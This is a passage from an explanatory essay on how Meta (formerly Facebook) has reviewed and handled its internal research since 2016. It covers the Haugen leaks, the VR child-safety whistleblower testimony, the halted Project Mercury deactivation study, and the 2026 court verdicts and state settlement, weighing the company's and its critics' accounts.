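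Seven sets of statements are a small sample, and an organization may behave better or worse than its published principles suggest. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the decisions about whom to invite into these groups. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies and experts framed the debate than of how they behaved.

Hoffmann also doubted self-review in AI. Susser (2019) reports in *Ethics alone can't fix big tech* that Hoffmann agreed with Kate Crawford, a co-founder of New York University's AI Now Institute, that corporate ethics efforts relied too much on companies policing themselves. Crawford wanted outside oversight.

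## What has become known about research review at the company since 2016?

Most of what outsiders have learned about Meta's internal research since 2016 concerns its findings. Leaks, testimony and lawsuits have raised the question of whether the company hides results it dislikes. That is separate from whether a study treats its subjects ethically, which research review is supposed to assess. Facebook published the emotional contagion study even though it had experimented on people without asking them, and a company could also get proper consent from everyone in a study and then withhold the results.

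### What Meta has published about its reviewers

Meta's main public account of the review process is still the one from 2016. Since then, the company does not appear to have named the reviewers, disclosed how many proposals they refused, or given outsiders a way to inspect their decisions. It is unclear whether the five-person group still exists in the same form.

Bloomberg's *If You're a Facebook User, You're Also a Research Subject* (2018) reports that the outcry over the contagion study had made Facebook's research operations more formal and cautious. The review body still had no outside expert, and its policy and public relations staff would naturally ask how a study might look, which only partly overlaps with whether it is ethical. For example, a survey about whether Facebook makes people lonely could greatly embarrass the company without harming the people who answer it.

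Facebook also kept a public database of the research it had chosen to publish, which listed more than 470 papers in 2018. More than 180 were about artificial intelligence and only one was about elections. The database left out a 2015 paper that two employees had written with Aleksandr Kogan, the professor at the center of the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the political use of Facebook users' data. Facebook said the omission was an accident.

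When Facebook gave data to outside academics, it kept the right to veto or edit their papers. None of the professors Bloomberg spoke to knew of Facebook blocking a paper. But Dean Eckles, a former Facebook data scientist who had moved to MIT, said that researchers with no guaranteed right to publish avoid work that might be critical. If so, the veto could discourage critical research even if Facebook never used it.

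Some later programs gave outsiders more independence. In 2018 Facebook agreed to let an outside academic council choose research projects on elections and to let the scholars publish whatever they found. The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, added an extra stage of ethics review to its grants for this kind of work. In another program, the Center for Open Science runs the selection of proposals, and Meta's only role is to respond to requests for data.

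Meta still checks the results of outside researchers who use its data platform. Its *Policy guide* says they may not share their outputs publicly until the company has reviewed them. The outputs must not contain personal data, a rule that protects users, or confidential company information, a rule that mainly protects Meta.

Meta let an outsider observe its studies of the 2020 US election more closely. Employees and academics carried out the studies together. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told Tech Policy Press that he had observed many of the meetings and had access to emails, working papers and governing documents. He judged the research rigorous but described the academics' position as "independence by permission", because Meta had so much control over the conditions. His access was unusually good, but it covered only that collaboration, not the company's everyday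 experiments.

### The documents Frances Haugen released

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. One slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In October Haugen told a Senate subcommittee that the company intentionally hid vital information from the public.

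Facebook replied that the figure referred to girls who had already said they had problems with body image, not to all teenage girls. The researchers had asked about 12 problems. On each of the other 11, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Facebook also pointed out that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers. Mark Zuckerberg asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would have built such a large research program.

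These are reasonable objections to how people read the slide. The figure also came from teenagers' own views about what made them feel worse, which can't establish that Instagram was the cause. But Facebook could have explained this when it had the results, and it released the slides with its own notes only after the newspaper had reported on them. Zuckerberg's point is a decent answer to the charge that the company ignored its research, but a weaker one to the charge that it kept the research from the public.

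The argument in 2021 was almost entirely about the findings, like the worrying result about body image. To judge how the company had treated the teenagers, an ethics reviewer would need to know things the findings don't show, such as whether their parents had agreed and what the researchers did if someone mentioned self-harm.

### Lawyers and child-safety research

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee about studies of children who used the company's virtual reality (VR) headsets. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) accused Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers, and thanked five other current and former employees who joined the disclosure. According to the *Washington Post*, the group said that after the 2021 leak, company lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research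 on young people's safety in VR. The researchers said the lawyers wanted Meta to be able to deny knowing about harm.

Cayce Savage worked at Meta from 2019 to 2023 and led research on youth safety in VR. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage said it had become clear that the company was uninterested in listening to its users or putting their safety first.

The most specific allegation concerned an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy told Sattizahn that strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother through Meta's headsets. Sattizahn said that a supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the boy's specific allegations, according to a PBS News report based on the *Post*'s account.

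Meta said it deleted data because privacy rules require deletion when a company has collected information from a child under 13 without a parent's verified consent. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) called Meta's responses to the *Post* "dishonest, at best".

Deleting the recording could have been the right way to treat the family if nobody had properly agreed to let Meta keep it, and an IRB might have required the deletion. Privacy is a much less convincing reason to leave the incident out of the report, since the researchers could probably have described it without identifying anyone. Ethics reviewers would also want a plan for what to do when a child describes abuse, because the researchers may need to help the child as well as protect the data.

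Meta told Fox News that the claims at the hearing were "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to Reality Labs, its VR division, since the start of 2022, including some on youth safety and well-being. *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025) rejected the company's claim that the researchers had stitched a few examples together into a false story.

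Meta's figure doesn't settle the dispute, because the company could have approved 180 studies and still let lawyers remove the questions most likely to produce damaging answers. To find out, an outsider would need to see the original proposals, the changes made to them, and the number of studies Meta refused. They would also need to know who approved the studies, since a lawyer protecting the company from lawsuits and a reviewer protecting children might call a proposal too sensitive for different reasons.

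### The study that Meta stopped

Court filings reported in November 2025 described an experiment that seems to have raised fewer consent problems. In 2020, Meta researchers began Project Mercury, working with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. According to internal documents described in a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The report doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the differences.

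In a lawsuit against Meta and other social media companies, US school districts allege that Meta found causal evidence of harm and called off further work rather than publish the findings. Meta denied burying the findings. It said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed, according to ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research*.

In comments reproduced by Legal Reader, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that Mercury was a pilot for a larger study and that the researchers had designed it to overcome expectation effects. The pilot failed to do this, so they did not continue.

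An expectation effect occurs when people feel or report a change because they expect one. Someone who believes that Facebook makes them anxious may say they feel calmer after a week away, even if leaving made no difference. Drug trials deal with this by giving some patients a dummy pill, but a study of quitting Facebook can't do the same because participants know whether they have quit. Researchers could ask people beforehand what they expected and see whether those with no strong expectations also improved, though this would only partly solve the problem.

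The contagion study avoided this difficulty because its subjects didn't know they were in an experiment, which was also the main ethical objection to it. Project Mercury's participants at least knew they had stopped using Facebook, so Meta could hardly have run that study in the same secrecy. From what is public, Mercury looks like the more respectful of the two studies, but the company published only the contagion study's results.

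Stone's criticism of the method is plausible, and researchers often abandon a larger study after a disappointing pilot. But Meta was judging a result that it had strong reasons to dislike. It could have published the pilot with its objections and let other researchers judge the result. The school districts' account has a weakness too, because lawyers who want to win a case choose which internal documents to quote.

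The halted study shows one limit of Facebook's 2016 process. Reviewers decided whether research should begin, so they could have approved Mercury for good reasons and still had no say in what happened to the results. Yet one of their criteria was that research should be expected to bring some improvement for society, users or Facebook. If the company shelves unwelcome findings, participants may have accepted the inconvenience for a benefit that never reached them, which would wrong them as well as the public.

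A pattern of buried findings would be a reason to doubt that employees, including ethics reviewers, can easily act against the company's interests. It would not show that the researchers had failed to get consent or had exposed anyone to too much risk, or that the reviewers were careless. Someone would have to look at the reviewers' own decisions to know whether they had given in to pressure to protect the company.

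### What the courts have decided

The clearest finding about concealment came in March 2026, when a New Mexico jury decided that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its sites, and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August the judge added $567 million to address the harm, most of it for treatment services, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta said it would appeal, and that it had been transparent about how hard it is to find and remove harmful content and the people responsible.

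This jury verdict is stronger evidence than an allegation in a filing. But it concerns what Meta knew, which the company could have learned from users' complaints as well as from research. It does not establish whether Meta treated the subjects of any particular study ethically.

The day after that verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The Los Angeles case was about the products' effects, so it bears even less on research review.

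No jury in the school districts' federal litigation has yet decided which account of Project Mercury is right. Meta settled the first case, brought by Breathitt County School District, in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers as saying that about 1,200 districts remained. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, said the next of these trials would be in January 2027.

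In August 2026 Meta also agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. The states had accused it of misleading the public about the risks to young users. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the states relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained through the courts. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The court has since approved the settlement by entering a consent judgment.

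A company that expects its own studies to be used as evidence in court may do fewer of them or let lawyers control the questions. The VR researchers alleged something close to this after the 2021 leak.

The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor will check Meta's compliance each year for five years, according to Meta (2026). If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public was unlikely to see the data.

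This is much more outside scrutiny than Facebook described in 2016, but it applies to the protections for teenagers Meta agreed to provide. Neither Meta's summary nor the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) mentions outside review of research proposals or a duty to publish internal studies. California's summary says Meta may not make false or misleading statements about its safety features. Meta would therefore take a legal risk if it called a feature safe when its own research showed otherwise, though it might still be able to say nothing.

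Meta also says the agreement will establish an independent foundation for research on teenagers' well-being. The company will give it data from users who have consented, so the foundation's researchers could study some of the same questions as Meta's employees without depending on Meta to publish the answers.
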